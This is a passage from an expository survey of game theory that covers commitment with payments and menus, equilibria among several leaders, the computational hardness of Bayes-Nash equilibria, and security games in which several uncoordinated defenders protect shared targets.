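A leader can also promise to pay the follower for certain outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the leader knows the follower's type, solving one linear program per follower action still finds the best combination of strategy and payments. With several possible types, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one action, a case that is trivial without payments.

The proof turns a pricing problem into a game. A seller sets prices for several items, and a buyer of unknown type wants at most one of them. The follower's action "take item *i*" gives the leader 100 and costs the follower 100 minus the item's value to it. If the leader promises to pay 80 for that action, it keeps 20, and a follower who values the item at 30 gains 10, as if the item had a price of 20. Finding the best payments would therefore also find the best prices, which no efficient algorithm can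 do unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in less than exponential time. Signals don't help, because they could only tell the follower about the leader's action, and this leader has only one.

In this model the payments cannot depend on the type, and the seller cannot offer a 50 per cent chance of an item at a lower price. Gan and colleagues' algorithm also covers payments, so a leader who may offer lotteries over payment schemes can find its best menu, or one arbitrarily close to it, in polynomial time. They report the same pattern for contracts between employers and workers with private information, where single contracts and menus of fixed contracts are hard to optimise but menus of randomised contracts are not.

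### When a leader can use a menu

A menu works only if the follower can report a type and the leader can act on the report. The police in Los Angeles could not ask attackers for their type, and they had to use the same checkpoint schedule for everyone who drove past. A rail operator has more options, because it can post different announcements at different stations without asking passengers for their type.

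The follower must also trust the leader to run the lottery as announced. In the ring example, the leader gets nothing when it draws Pass, so it would like to draw again. Xu and colleagues argue that a firm that meets many start-ups has reason to follow its announced scheme, since later start-ups learn from how it treated earlier ones. A leader who meets only one follower would need another way to commit to its scheme.

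A leader who cannot rely on the follower's reports may be able to investigate the follower's type, as employers do with interviews and internships. Gan and colleagues model this as buying a noisy signal of the type, with more informative signals costing more. Choosing the best signal is NP-hard, even to approximate and even if the follower takes no action.

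## Two leaders at once and the equilibrium between them

A leader who offers a menu still decides alone, but in many markets several players can commit, and each must do so before knowing what the others will announce. For example, in a deregulated electricity market, a few large firms may fix their output first, and smaller firms then observe those decisions and choose their own. *Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Hu and Fukushima, 2015) surveys models of such markets.

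### The game and its equilibrium

Suppose there are *N* leaders and one follower, who has type θ with probability μ(θ). The leaders announce their commitments *x*₁, …, *x*_N simultaneously. The follower sees every announcement, but not the actions that the leaders will later draw, and plays its best response *b*_θ(*x*₁, …, *x*_N). Leader *i* then expects

*U*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*_N) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · *L*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*_N, *b*_θ(*x*₁, …, *x*_N)),

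where *L*ᵢ is leader *i*'s average payoff over the actions that the commitments may draw. The announcements form an equilibrium if no leader can raise its own *U*ᵢ by changing its announcement while the other leaders keep theirs.

A leader considering a new announcement holds its rivals' announcements fixed, but not the follower's response, because the follower will see the new announcement before it acts. The equilibrium between leaders reduces to the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium when there is only one leader, and to an ordinary Nash equilibrium among the leaders when the follower has only one action.

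A leader may also pick its announcement at random. It could privately toss a coin to choose between announcing "Up half the time" and "Up a quarter of the time". This differs from announcing "Up three-eighths of the time", because the follower sees which announcement the coin produced. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) defines a mixed equilibrium among leaders in which each leader chooses a probability distribution over finitely many announcements.

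Leaders can have private information too. A power company may know its own fuel costs but not its rivals'. The equilibrium is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each type of each leader has its own announcement or lottery over announcements.

### A rival's announcement works like a follower type

Suppose leader 1 has one rival, leader 2, who announces *y* with probability σ(*y*), either because it randomises or because its choice depends on private information. Leader 1 may know σ, but it has to announce *x* before it learns *y*. The follower sees both. Leader 1 therefore expects

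Σ_y Σ_θ σ(*y*) · μ(θ) · *L*₁(*x*, *y*, *b*_θ(*x*, *y*)).

This is the leader's payoff in a Bayesian Stackelberg game whose follower types are the pairs (θ, *y*), each with probability σ(*y*) · μ(θ). A follower of type θ who has heard *y* has fixed payoffs against each of leader 1's actions, so it has its own best-response regions. It makes no difference to leader 1 whether the follower goes Left because of its own tastes or because of leader 2's announcement. Leader 1's best response to σ is therefore a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, even if everyone knows the follower's own type, and solvers such as DOBSS and HUNTER can compute it.

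In *Learning Correlated Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Multi-Leader-Single-Follower Games*, Yu, Xu and Chen (2022) write a leader's expected loss as the same kind of average. In their model the follower sees the leaders' actual actions, not only their probabilities, and each leader can treat the follower as part of its environment.

The number of types leader 1 faces grows quickly with the number of rivals who randomise. If the follower has five types and each of three rivals randomises over four announcements, leader 1 faces 4³ × 5 = 320 types. With 30 rivals who each randomise over two announcements, it faces more than a billion types, even if the follower has only one. If every rival makes one announcement for certain, leader 1 can predict the announcements in equilibrium, and the rivals add no types.

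Private information on the leaders' side can make an equilibrium hard to find even when the follower has none. The independent-set game had one equally likely follower type for each of the *K* vertices of a graph. Suppose instead that the follower has a single type and leader 2 has the *K* types. Leader 2 of type *v* gets 1 for announcing vertex *v* and 0 for announcing any other, and a follower who hears *v* has the payoffs that type *v* had before. In every equilibrium leader 2 announces its own vertex, so leader 1 again has to find the largest independent set. The limit on fast approximation that Gan and colleagues cite for one leader also applies here.

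### Quiet and Loud

Let the leader of the two-type game be leader 1. It announces the probability *p* of Up, and gets 3 + *p* if the follower goes Right and 1 + *p* if it goes Left. Leader 2 announces either Quiet or Loud. The follower has no private information. After Quiet it has the payoffs of type A, so it goes Right if *p* is at most 1/2. After Loud it has the payoffs of type B, so it goes Right only if *p* is at most 1/4. When it is indifferent it goes Right, which suits leader 1. Leader 2's payoffs are:

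| Leader 2's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 0 | 1 |
| **Loud** | 2 | 0 |

No pair of single announcements is an equilibrium. If leader 2 announces Quiet, leader 1's best response is 1/2. If leader 1 announces 1/2, leader 2 prefers Loud, because the follower then goes Left. Leader 1's best response to Loud is 1/4. The follower then goes Right whatever leader 2 announces, so leader 2 prefers Quiet, and leader 1 would go back to 1/2.

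Allowing leader 2 to announce odds does not help. If it announced that it would draw Quiet 60 per cent of the time, and the follower had to respond before the draw, the follower would switch at some value of *p* between 1/4 and 1/2. Leader 1 would announce exactly that value, and leader 2 would get 0.6, when it could get 2 by switching to Loud.

An equilibrium exists if both leaders randomise in private. Against any mixture of Quiet and Loud, leader 1's best commitment is 1/4 or 1/2, as in the two-type game, so only those two announcements matter. Each cell gives leader 1's payoff, then leader 2's.

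| | Quiet | Loud |
|---|---|---|
| ***p* = 1/2** | 3.5, 1 | 1.5, 2 |
| ***p* = 1/4** | 3.25, 1 | 3.25, 0 |

If leader 2 announces Quiet with probability α, leader 1 is indifferent between announcing 1/2 and 1/4 when α = 7/8, as in the two-type game. If leader 1 announces 1/2 with probability β, leader 2 gets 1 from Quiet and 2β from Loud, and these payoffs are equal when β = 1/2. In equilibrium, leader 2 therefore announces Quiet with probability 7/8, and leader 1 announces 1/2 or 1/4 with equal probability. Leader 1's expected payoff is 3.25 and leader 2's is 1. No other equilibrium exists, because any other α gives leader 1 a single best announcement, and leader 2 would then have a single best reply.

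Leader 1 could not replace its coin toss by announcing the average, 3/8, because the follower would then go Left after Loud, and leader 1 would get 3.125.

Leader 2's randomisation can be reinterpreted as private information. Suppose that with probability 7/8 leader 2 is a shy type, who gets an extra 0.01 from Quiet, and otherwise a showy type, who gets an extra 0.01 from Loud. If leader 1 announces 1/2 half the time, the shy type strictly prefers Quiet (1.01 against 1) and the showy type strictly prefers Loud. Leader 1 still faces Quiet with probability 7/8 and so remains indifferent. The result is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with the same announcements and the same probabilities. Leader 1 could also have two equally likely types, one who slightly likes Up and announces 1/2, and one who slightly dislikes it and announces 1/4. Neither leader would then randomise over announcements.

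The types need not occur in exactly these proportions. If leader 2 is shy with probability 0.95, the shy type announces Quiet about 92 per cent of the time, which keeps the overall probability of Quiet at 7/8. Leader 1 announces 1/2 with probability 0.505 to keep the shy type indifferent.

### Ties that the leaders want broken differently

At *p* = 1/4 a follower who has heard Loud is indifferent. Leader 1 wants it to go Right and leader 2 wants it to go Left, so the rule that ties go to the leader does not determine its choice. Yu and colleagues point out that if each leader assumes the follower will break ties in its favour, the leaders expect different responses to the same announcements. They avoid the problem by assuming that the follower always has a unique best response. Hu and Fukushima distinguish optimistic and pessimistic equilibria according to what the leaders expect of the followers.

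Suppose this tie goes to leader 2 instead, and leader 2 announces Quiet with probability 3/4. Leader 1 then gets:

| Leader 1 announces | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.249 | 3.249 |
| 1/4 | 2.75 |
| 1/2 | 3 |

Leader 1 can get as close to 3.25 as it likes by announcing just under 1/4, but no announcement gives it 3.25, so it has no exact best response. It also has no exact best response whenever leader 2 announces Quiet with probability below 7/8. At 7/8 or above, leader 1's only best response is 1/2, and against 1/2 leader 2 always announces Loud. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium, even if both leaders may randomise.

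An ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε. For example, leader 2 can announce Quiet with probability 7/8 while leader 1 announces 1/2 or 0.2499 with equal probability. Leader 2 is indifferent, and leader 1 could gain at most 0.00005 by changing its strategy. But some games where several defenders protect the same targets have no approximate equilibrium.

An exact equilibrium exists again if leader 1 may announce only whole percentages. The follower's responses then define an ordinary finite game between the leaders, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. In equilibrium, leader 1 announces 50 or 24 per cent with equal probability, and leader 2 announces Quiet with probability 0.87. Ties cause trouble when a leader can choose from a continuum of commitments, because its payoff jumps at a border and Nash's theorem requires payoffs that change continuously. An equilibrium can also fail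 to exist for other reasons when the set of commitments is unbounded. Carvalho and colleagues prove that, in one class of such games, deciding whether a mixed equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

Because an equilibrium among the leaders may not exist, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, replace it with an agreement. A device draws a joint plan from publicly known probabilities and privately tells each player what to do. The leaders decide in turn whether to accept the agreement and follow their instructions, or to leave and become followers, who obey only if it is in their interest. An agreement is stable if no leader gains by leaving.

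A stable agreement always exists, because the device can draw from the same *correlated equilibrium* no matter which leader leaves. In a correlated equilibrium, each player who knows its own instruction and how the device chose it does best to follow it. Castiglioni and colleagues look for stable agreements that cannot be changed to benefit one leader without hurting another. These also exist, and in many kinds of game they can be found in polynomial time. But the leaders need a device they all trust and a way to bind themselves to its instructions, which competing firms or agencies may not have.

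### Optimisation against fixed points

A single leader can compute which of two commitments earns more, and branch and bound can discard a candidate whose upper bound is too low. Two leaders have no common objective for comparing candidates. With ties broken in leader 1's favour, the payoffs in the Quiet/Loud game have their highest sum, 4.5, when leader 1 announces 1/2 and leader 2 announces Quiet. This is not an equilibrium, because leader 2 would switch to Loud and get 2 instead of 1. In the mixed equilibrium the payoffs add up to 4.25.

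One can instead solve the leaders' problems in turn, holding the other announcements fixed each time, and repeat until nothing changes. Hu and Fukushima call this diagonalisation and describe it as one of the early methods for multi-leader games. If the procedure stops, it has found an equilibrium, since each announcement is a best response to the others. In the Quiet/Loud game the procedure never stops, cycling from 1/2 to Loud to 1/4 to Quiet and back to 1/2.

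The procedure may also stop at different equilibria depending on where it starts. Suppose leader 2's payoffs from Loud are swapped, so that it gets 2 from Right and 0 from Left. Now leader 2 prefers Quiet against 1/2 and Loud against 1/4, and both (1/2, Quiet) and (1/4, Loud) are equilibria. Leaders 1 and 2 get 3.5 and 1 in the first, and 3.25 and 2 in the second. If each leader plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best, leader 1 announces 1/2 and leader 2 announces Loud, and they get 1.5 and 0. Finding one equilibrium with an algorithm therefore doesn't ensure that both leaders play it, whereas a single leader with two equally good commitments can pick either.

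An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of the leaders' best responses, meaning that each leader's announcement is a best response to the other's. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) studies *generalised circuits*, which are used in many hardness proofs for such problems. A generalised circuit has variables between 0 and 1 and gates that relate them, and the gates may form loops. Suppose one gate sets *y* equal to *x* and another sets *x* to 1 − *y*. If *x* starts at 0 or 1 and the gates update in turn, the values switch between 0 and 1 for ever, but *x* = *y* = 1/2 satisfies both gates.

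Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every circuit has a solution, but finding one can be hard. Chen and colleagues introduced these circuits for their proof about two-player Nash equilibria. Proofs of this kind typically use a player's probability of choosing some action to represent a variable, and set the payoffs so that the players' best responses enforce the gates. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that solving a circuit with an error of ε at each gate is PPAD-complete for any constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time when ε is at least 1/6.

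Leaders who learn from repeated play can reach a correlated equilibrium without first solving a fixed-point problem. Yu and colleagues prove that if each leader has *n* actions and uses a suitable no-regret algorithm, their average play over *T* rounds comes within about √(*n* ln *n* / *T*) of a correlated equilibrium. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that distance is about 0.05, up to a constant factor. For the leaders in the Quiet/Loud table, the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed one, so their average play would approach the probabilities 7/8 and 1/2, even if their announcements kept cycling.

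### How hard Bayes-Nash equilibria are to find

In an ordinary game, a computer can look for an equilibrium in which no player randomises by checking every combination of actions. If players have types, the number of strategies each player has grows exponentially with its number of types, since it can choose a different action for each one. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2008 that deciding whether a two-player game has a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which no type randomises, is NP-complete.

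Their proof starts from *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether some *k* of the given subsets together contain every element of a set. Each player has *k* equally likely types, and its actions are to name a subset or an element. The payoffs do not depend on the types:

| A player's payoff | Other names a subset | Other names an element |
|---|---|---|
| **Names subset *S*** | 1 | 2 if *S* contains it, otherwise 1 |
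| **Names element *s*** | −3*k* if the subset contains *s*, otherwise 3 | −3*k* |

If *k* subsets cover all the elements, each player can name the *i*-th subset when it is of type *i*. Any element then lies in at least one of the *k* subsets, so naming an element loses 3*k* with probability at least 1/*k* and gains at most 3 otherwise. The average payoff is at most −3/*k*, whereas naming a subset gives 1, so this is an equilibrium.

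Conversely, suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which the players name only subsets. Each player names at most *k* of them. If one player's subsets missed an element, the other could name it and get 3 instead of 1, so the subsets form a cover. Players never name elements in a pure equilibrium. If one player sometimes names an element, the other never does, since it would lose 3*k* with probability at least 1/*k*. The other player does best to name, at least sometimes, a subset that contains one of the first player's elements. Naming that element then gives the first player a negative average payoff, so it would do better to name a subset. The only role of the types in this proof is to let a player use several actions without randomising.

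*Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that finding even an approximate pure equilibrium is NP-hard, including in games that have an exact one. If all pairs of types are equally likely, however, an algorithm can find an approximate pure equilibrium in time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

If types may randomise, every finite Bayesian game has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because the Harsanyi transformation turns it into an ordinary game to which Nash's theorem applies. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because it is already PPAD-hard in ordinary games, which are Bayesian games with one type per player.

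Types also make approximation harder. For a fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game takes far less than exponential time. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that for some fixed ε the same problem is PPAD-complete in two-player Bayesian games, even with 14 actions per player. The proof starts from a game between two groups of many players, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with members of the other group. A two-player Bayesian game can imitate this one by having each type of the first player stand for a member of one group and each type of the second player stand for a member of the other. Since a player does not know the other's type, it averages its payoff over the possible types, and this average replaces the sum.

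The strongest hardness result concerns auctions. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) shows that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is PP-hard when a seller sells several items at once, each in its own second-price auction, and each bidder knows its own valuation but only the probabilities of the others'. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. PP is the class of problems no harder than deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for a PP-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP and Σ₂ᵖ quickly.

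In their proof, each item represents a clause of the formula, which contains three conditions on different variables. Each variable has a bidder with two equally likely types, "true" and "false". Each type values a clause at 1 if it satisfies that clause and at 0 otherwise, and its best strategy is to bid about that value. The bidders' types therefore form a random assignment, and some bidder bids about 1 for a clause exactly when the assignment satisfies it.

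One more bidder wants any single item, which is worth about 1.75 to it. It can bid high on one clause and win for certain. A random assignment satisfies that clause with probability 7/8, so the bidder pays about 7/8 on average and gains about 0.875. Or it can bid low on every clause and win something for free unless the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Bidding low gains 1.75 × 0.6 = 1.05 if 40 per cent of assignments satisfy the formula, but only 0.7 if 60 per cent do. The two options are equal at about one-half, so we can tell from the bidder's best response whether most assignments satisfy the formula.

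In this proof, every bidder but the last has an easy decision, yet finding or even checking the last bidder's best response is PP-hard. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) traces the difficulty to the rivals' bids, which implicitly define a distribution with exponentially many outcomes. A leader with many rivals faces the same kind of distribution. Cai and Papadimitriou's PP-hardness result applies only to almost exact equilibria. For equilibria with a small constant error, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

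Private information does not always make equilibria hard to find. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins one item and pays its own bid. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding equilibria when bidders' valuations are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when valuations may be correlated and both valuations and bids come from finite sets.

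*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of the same correlated auctions is PPAD-complete, even with only three possible bids. The proof builds a generalised circuit from auctions, using bidders' probabilities of bidding high as the variables. An auction affects everyone in it, so a bidder who supplies a gate's input might also react to its output. To prevent this, the proof adds auctions that copy one bidder's probability to another without changing the first bidder's incentives.

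An equilibrium may even be easier to compute than the best commitment, although the reverse holds in ordinary two-player games with known types. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, considers a defender who guards some of a list of targets against an attacker of unknown type. Finding the defender's best commitment is NP-hard. For Bayes-Nash equilibrium, he and his co-workers have an algorithm that seems fast, but they have not been able to prove that it always runs in polynomial time. Conitzer also cites a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra that in typical games of this kind, any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the players do not have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

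None of the games in these general results has a follower: the two players in the set-cover game, the bidders, and Conitzer's defender and attacker all choose without seeing one another's strategies. Finding an equilibrium among leaders is still PPAD-hard, because when the follower has only one action, the leaders are playing an ordinary finite game. The favourable results do not carry over so easily, because even checking that one leader's announcement is a best response to the others' can mean solving a Bayesian Stackelberg problem.

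## Several defenders of the same targets

Coast Guard boats and local police patrol some major US ports independently of each other. A smuggler can watch both and go where their combined patrols leave the biggest gap. Both agencies want to catch the smuggler, but they may disagree about which part of the port matters most. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) extends the airport game to such cases, which have several leaders, called defenders, and one attacker.

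### Two patrol boats in a port

Each defender *i* has a number of identical resources, such as boats, and commits to a probability *x*ᵢ(*t*) of guarding each target *t*. One guard is enough to stop an attack. The defenders draw their actions independently, so the probability that somebody guards target *t*, its *coverage*, is

*c*(*t*) = 1 − Πᵢ [1 − *x*ᵢ(*t*)].

The attacker sees the coverage of every target and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff. Each defender gets one payoff if the attack fails and a lower one if it succeeds, and both payoffs depend on the target and the defender.

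Suppose the police and the Coast Guard have one boat each and three targets to protect. The attacker gets 1 from a successful attack anywhere and 0 from a failed one, so it goes for the target with the least coverage. The defenders' payoffs, with a failed attack first, are:

| Target attacked | Police | Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Town quay** | 1, 0 | 5, 4 |
| **Container yard** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
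| **Tanker berth** | 5, 4 | 1, 0 |

The police would rather see an attack succeed at the tanker berth than fail at the town quay, while the Coast Guard would rather see one succeed at the quay than fail at the berth. Each agency therefore uses its boat partly to stop the attacker and partly to divert the attacker to the target that matters more to the other agency.

### Whom should a tie favour?

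In equilibrium the attacker is usually indifferent between several targets. If it strictly preferred one, the defenders could move a little protection to that target from the others, and the attacker would still attack it but succeed less often.

A single defender can settle a tie by guarding its preferred target slightly less. Suppose all three targets in the port have the same coverage. Breaking the tie in the police's favour sends the attacker to the tanker berth, while breaking it in the Coast Guard's favour sends the attacker to the town quay, so the rule "ties favour the leader" does not determine what the attacker does. The Quiet/Loud game had this conflict at one commitment, but ties are normal in security games.

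Letting each defender assume that the attacker will break ties in that defender's favour leads to absurd results. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) gives an example in which two defenders each own one target and protection costs almost nothing. If neither protects its target, each assumes that the attacker will choose the other target, so neither sees a reason to change. Yet the attacker will hit one of them, and its owner could have diverted the attack to the other target with a tiny amount of protection.

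Lou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker picks at random among tied targets. Gan and colleagues assume that each defender expects an attack on whichever tied target is worst for it. The police and the Coast Guard then expect attacks in different places, which Mutzari and colleagues call unrealistic. But this pessimistic rule gives each defender a payoff it can count on however the attacker breaks ties.

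### A game without an exact equilibrium

Under the pessimistic rule, even a single defender may have no best commitment. In an example from Mutzari and colleagues, a defender has two guards and two targets, and the attacker again gets 1 from success and 0 from failure. The defender gets 3 if an attack on target 1 fails and 2 if it succeeds. It gets 1 if an attack on target 2 fails and 0 if it succeeds.

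| Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Target attacked | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, by the pessimistic rule | 1 |

The defender can get as close to 3 as it likes but never reach it. If the attacker tossed a coin at the tie, full coverage would give the defender 2, and there would still be no best commitment. If the attacker broke the tie in the defender's favour, the defender would get exactly 3, but only while the attacker's payoffs from the two targets are exactly equal. If the attacker gained slightly more from a failed attack on target 2, it would attack target 2, and the defender would get 1.

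Even if the guards are divided between two defenders who both have these payoffs, one defender can always gain by changing its coverage. If the attacker goes for target 1, that target has less than full coverage, and one of the defenders can gain by guarding it a little more. In every other case, one of them can gain by guarding target 1 less or target 2 more.

Some games do have exact equilibria, but Gan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a list of ℓ triples drawn from 3*k* elements, and the question whether some *k* of the triples contain every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a defender with one guard. The targets are the 3*k* elements and ℓ − *k* extra targets, with these payoffs:

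| | Element in the defender's triple | Any other element | Extra target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, attack fails** | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| **Defender, attack succeeds** | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| **Attacker, attack succeeds** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Attacker, attack fails** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that *k* triples together contain every element exactly once. Each defender of those triples can guard each of its own three elements a third of the time, while each of the other defenders guards one extra target all the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 2 from every target. Each defender also gets 2 from the tied target that is worst for it. If it guarded any target less, the attacker would attack that target and the defender's payoff would fall, so the defenders are in an exact equilibrium.

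If no such triples exist, there is no equilibrium. In any equilibrium the attacker would be indifferent between all the targets, and no defender would guard elements outside its own triple, because it would welcome an attack there. Since a target has full coverage only if one defender guards it all the time, fully covering the extra targets would leave just *k* defenders for the elements, and those *k* cannot reach every element. So the extra targets have less than full coverage, and each element has less than a third. Each defender then does worse from an attack on its own triple than from an attack on an extra target. Any defender who guards an extra target would gain by guarding it slightly less, because the attacker would then strictly prefer that target.

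### Why approximate equilibria exist

That last move barely lowers the defender's payoff, which suggests looking for ε-equilibria instead. Gan and colleagues prove that one exists for every positive ε as long as every defender wants every attack to fail. If a defender wants an attack on some target to succeed, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist.

Their proof treats each target as a water tank and protection as water. Each tank's width is chosen so that the water level tracks the drop in the attacker's expected payoff from that target. If pipes joined the tanks, the water would settle at one level, and every protected target would attract the attacker equally. Under any other allocation, some defender could gain by moving protection from a safer target to a weaker one.

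To find an equilibrium, choose a level and let the defenders fill the tanks one after another. Each starts with the target where it least wants an attack, fills that tank up to the line, and moves on to the next until its resources run out. If the tanks are not all full to the line at the end, lower the line. If a defender has resources left over, raise it. The amount of water needed changes continuously with the line, so repeated halving finds the level at which the defenders use exactly what they have. (If some target reaches full coverage first, the line cannot rise further, and the proof treats that case separately.)

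Let *t*\* be the last target to receive any protection. No defender has guarded a target that it would rather see attacked than *t*\*, so a defender who reduces its protection of a target can't draw the attack to one it prefers. No defender has spare resources to push the attacker away from *t*\* either. One defender who guards *t*\* then reduces its protection there by a tiny amount δ. The attacker now strictly prefers *t*\*, and no defender can gain more than a constant times δ by deviating.

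In the port, the police cover the town quay up to *c* and put their remaining 1 − *c* on the container yard. The Coast Guard covers the tanker berth up to *c* and also puts its remaining 1 − *c* on the yard. The yard's coverage is then 1 − *c*², which equals *c* when *c* is about 0.618. The yard is *t*\*. If the Coast Guard reduces its own coverage of the yard by 0.001, the attacker goes there, each agency gets about 2.618, and neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing its plan.

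Each agency in the port ranks the targets the same way at every level of coverage. In other games the ranking may change as coverage rises, but only at a limited number of levels, where some defender gets the same payoff from two targets. The general algorithm runs the construction once for each ranking and checks whether that ranking holds at the resulting level. If none does, there is a level where the ranking changes, and the ranking just below it produces a higher level while the ranking just above it produces a lower one. The defenders then divide their resources between these two rankings to reach exactly the level where the ranking changes.

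The result is a limit point of ε-equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Its probabilities may be irrational, as in the port, where *c* is (√5 − 1)/2. The algorithm therefore computes them to any chosen number of digits, in time polynomial in that number and the size of the game. The question is NP-hard if no error is allowed.

### Too much protection

The boats in the port cost nothing to use and are fixed in number, so the agencies compete only over where to put them. Lou and colleagues instead study defenders who pay for protection and own separate targets.

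In the simplest model, *n* defenders own one target each. A successful attack costs the owner *v*, and guarding a target all the time costs *s*. If all targets have the same coverage below 1, any defender can send the attacker elsewhere by protecting slightly more. The others do the same until everyone protects all the time. Full protection is the only equilibrium when *v* is at least *s*. When *v* is smaller, a fully protected owner would rather save the money and accept the attack, so no equilibrium exists. The best approximate equilibrium has coverage *v*/*s*.

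The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a single planner could achieve. With 50 defenders, *v* = 10 and *s* = 1, the defenders spend 50 in total. A planner would protect nothing and lose 10 to the one attack, so the price of anarchy is 5, and it doubles if the number of defenders doubles.

When each defender owns *k* targets, an exact equilibrium exists only if *v* is at least *ks*. With two defenders and the same costs, the ratio is 2 when each owns 10 targets and 2.5 when each owns 20, and it never exceeds 3.

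Lou and colleagues let a target cost its owner something even when nobody attacks it, and find that the ratio stays below a constant however many defenders there are. They call this surprising, and treat the unbounded ratio as a special case. But we can infer little from the bound about how the defenders behave. If each of the 50 targets also costs its owner 1 whether or not it is attacked, the total cost is 100 in equilibrium and 60 at best. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.67, but the waste is still 40 and grows by 1 with every extra defender.

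Defenders may also protect too little if damage spreads from one target to another, as in a power grid, because some of the benefit of protection goes to their neighbours. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets. When damage rarely spread, dividing the network among more defenders led to over-protection. When it spread easily, a moderate number of defenders left the network badly under-protected, while 64 defenders with one target each often came close to the optimum. In sections of three real power networks, over-protection was the main problem, and it occurred only when control was very fragmented. The simulated equilibria are approximate. The researchers let the defenders best respond in turn from many random starting points and kept the strategy profile in which defenders had the least to gain by deviating.

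### Patrols that cover several targets

A boat on its way to the container yard may also protect the town quay as it passes. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, Song, Ling and Fang (2023) show that an equilibrium may not exist when schedules cover several targets in this way. In their model, coverage from different defenders adds up, the attacker chooses the target with the least total coverage, and the defenders care only about which target is attacked. In equilibrium the attacker may choose any of the tied targets, but a defender who deviates expects the attacker to break ties against it.

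Their example has four targets in a square. Defender 1 can patrol the top row or the bottom row and wants the attack to fall on the top-left or bottom-right target. Defender 2 can patrol the left or the right column and prefers an attack on either of the other two targets.

Suppose the attacker is heading for the top left. If defender 1 spends less than about 53 per cent of its time on the top row, defender 2 can make the top right the weakest target by patrolling only the left column. If defender 1 spends more than about 47 per cent of its time there, defender 2 can make the bottom left the weakest by patrolling only the right column. At least one of these always works, so defender 2 can always move the attack away from defender 1's preferred pair, and by symmetry defender 1 can always move it back.

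The two ranges overlap because each patrol also gives one target outside its row or column a coverage of 0.1. Without this spillover, a half-and-half split would produce a tie and an equilibrium. Guarding a target slightly less solved the problem in the port example, but it does not help here, because a defender who deviates moves the attack to a different target and gains the whole difference between the two.

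An equilibrium exists again if a patrol may skip targets on its route, so that every subset of a schedule is also a schedule. In one equilibrium, defender 1 guards only the top right and bottom left, with a coverage of 0.55 each, and defender 2 guards only the bottom right. The attacker then attacks the unguarded top left. Defender 2 could move the attack to a target it prefers only by giving the top left and bottom right a coverage of more than 0.55 each. It can give them at most 0.55 each, and the attacker breaks the resulting tie against it.

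Song and colleagues prove that two defenders always have an equilibrium under this assumption, and give a polynomial-time algorithm to find one. The algorithm tries each target *t* in turn. An attack on *t* can be an equilibrium outcome if each defender can guard the targets that the other would rather see attacked than *t* at least as heavily as the other can guard *t* and the targets it likes less. Checking this takes at most four linear programs per target, and at least one target always passes. If both defenders would rather see some other target attacked than the one the algorithm finds, that target also passes, so they never have to accept an attack on one target when both prefer an attack on another. For three or more defenders, the proof also requires that no schedule covers a target more heavily than one the defender would less like to see attacked.

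The assumption suits a patrol boat, which can speed past a quay without protecting it. It fits less well when a defender protects a target just by being there, as an air marshal does on both flights of a round trip.

### Attackers who are not perfectly precise

These failures depend on an attacker who responds to any difference in payoffs, however small. Mutzari and colleagues replace this attacker with one who attacks each target with a probability that rises smoothly with the target's payoff. Any target whose payoff is more than δ below the best one is attacked with probability less than a small η. A slight change in coverage then changes these probabilities slightly instead of moving the whole attack, so no tie-breaking rule is needed.

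When δ and η are small, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to them. The defenders must know δ and η but not the exact odds. The same commitments remain an approximate equilibrium, with a larger error, if everyone's payoffs turn out slightly different.

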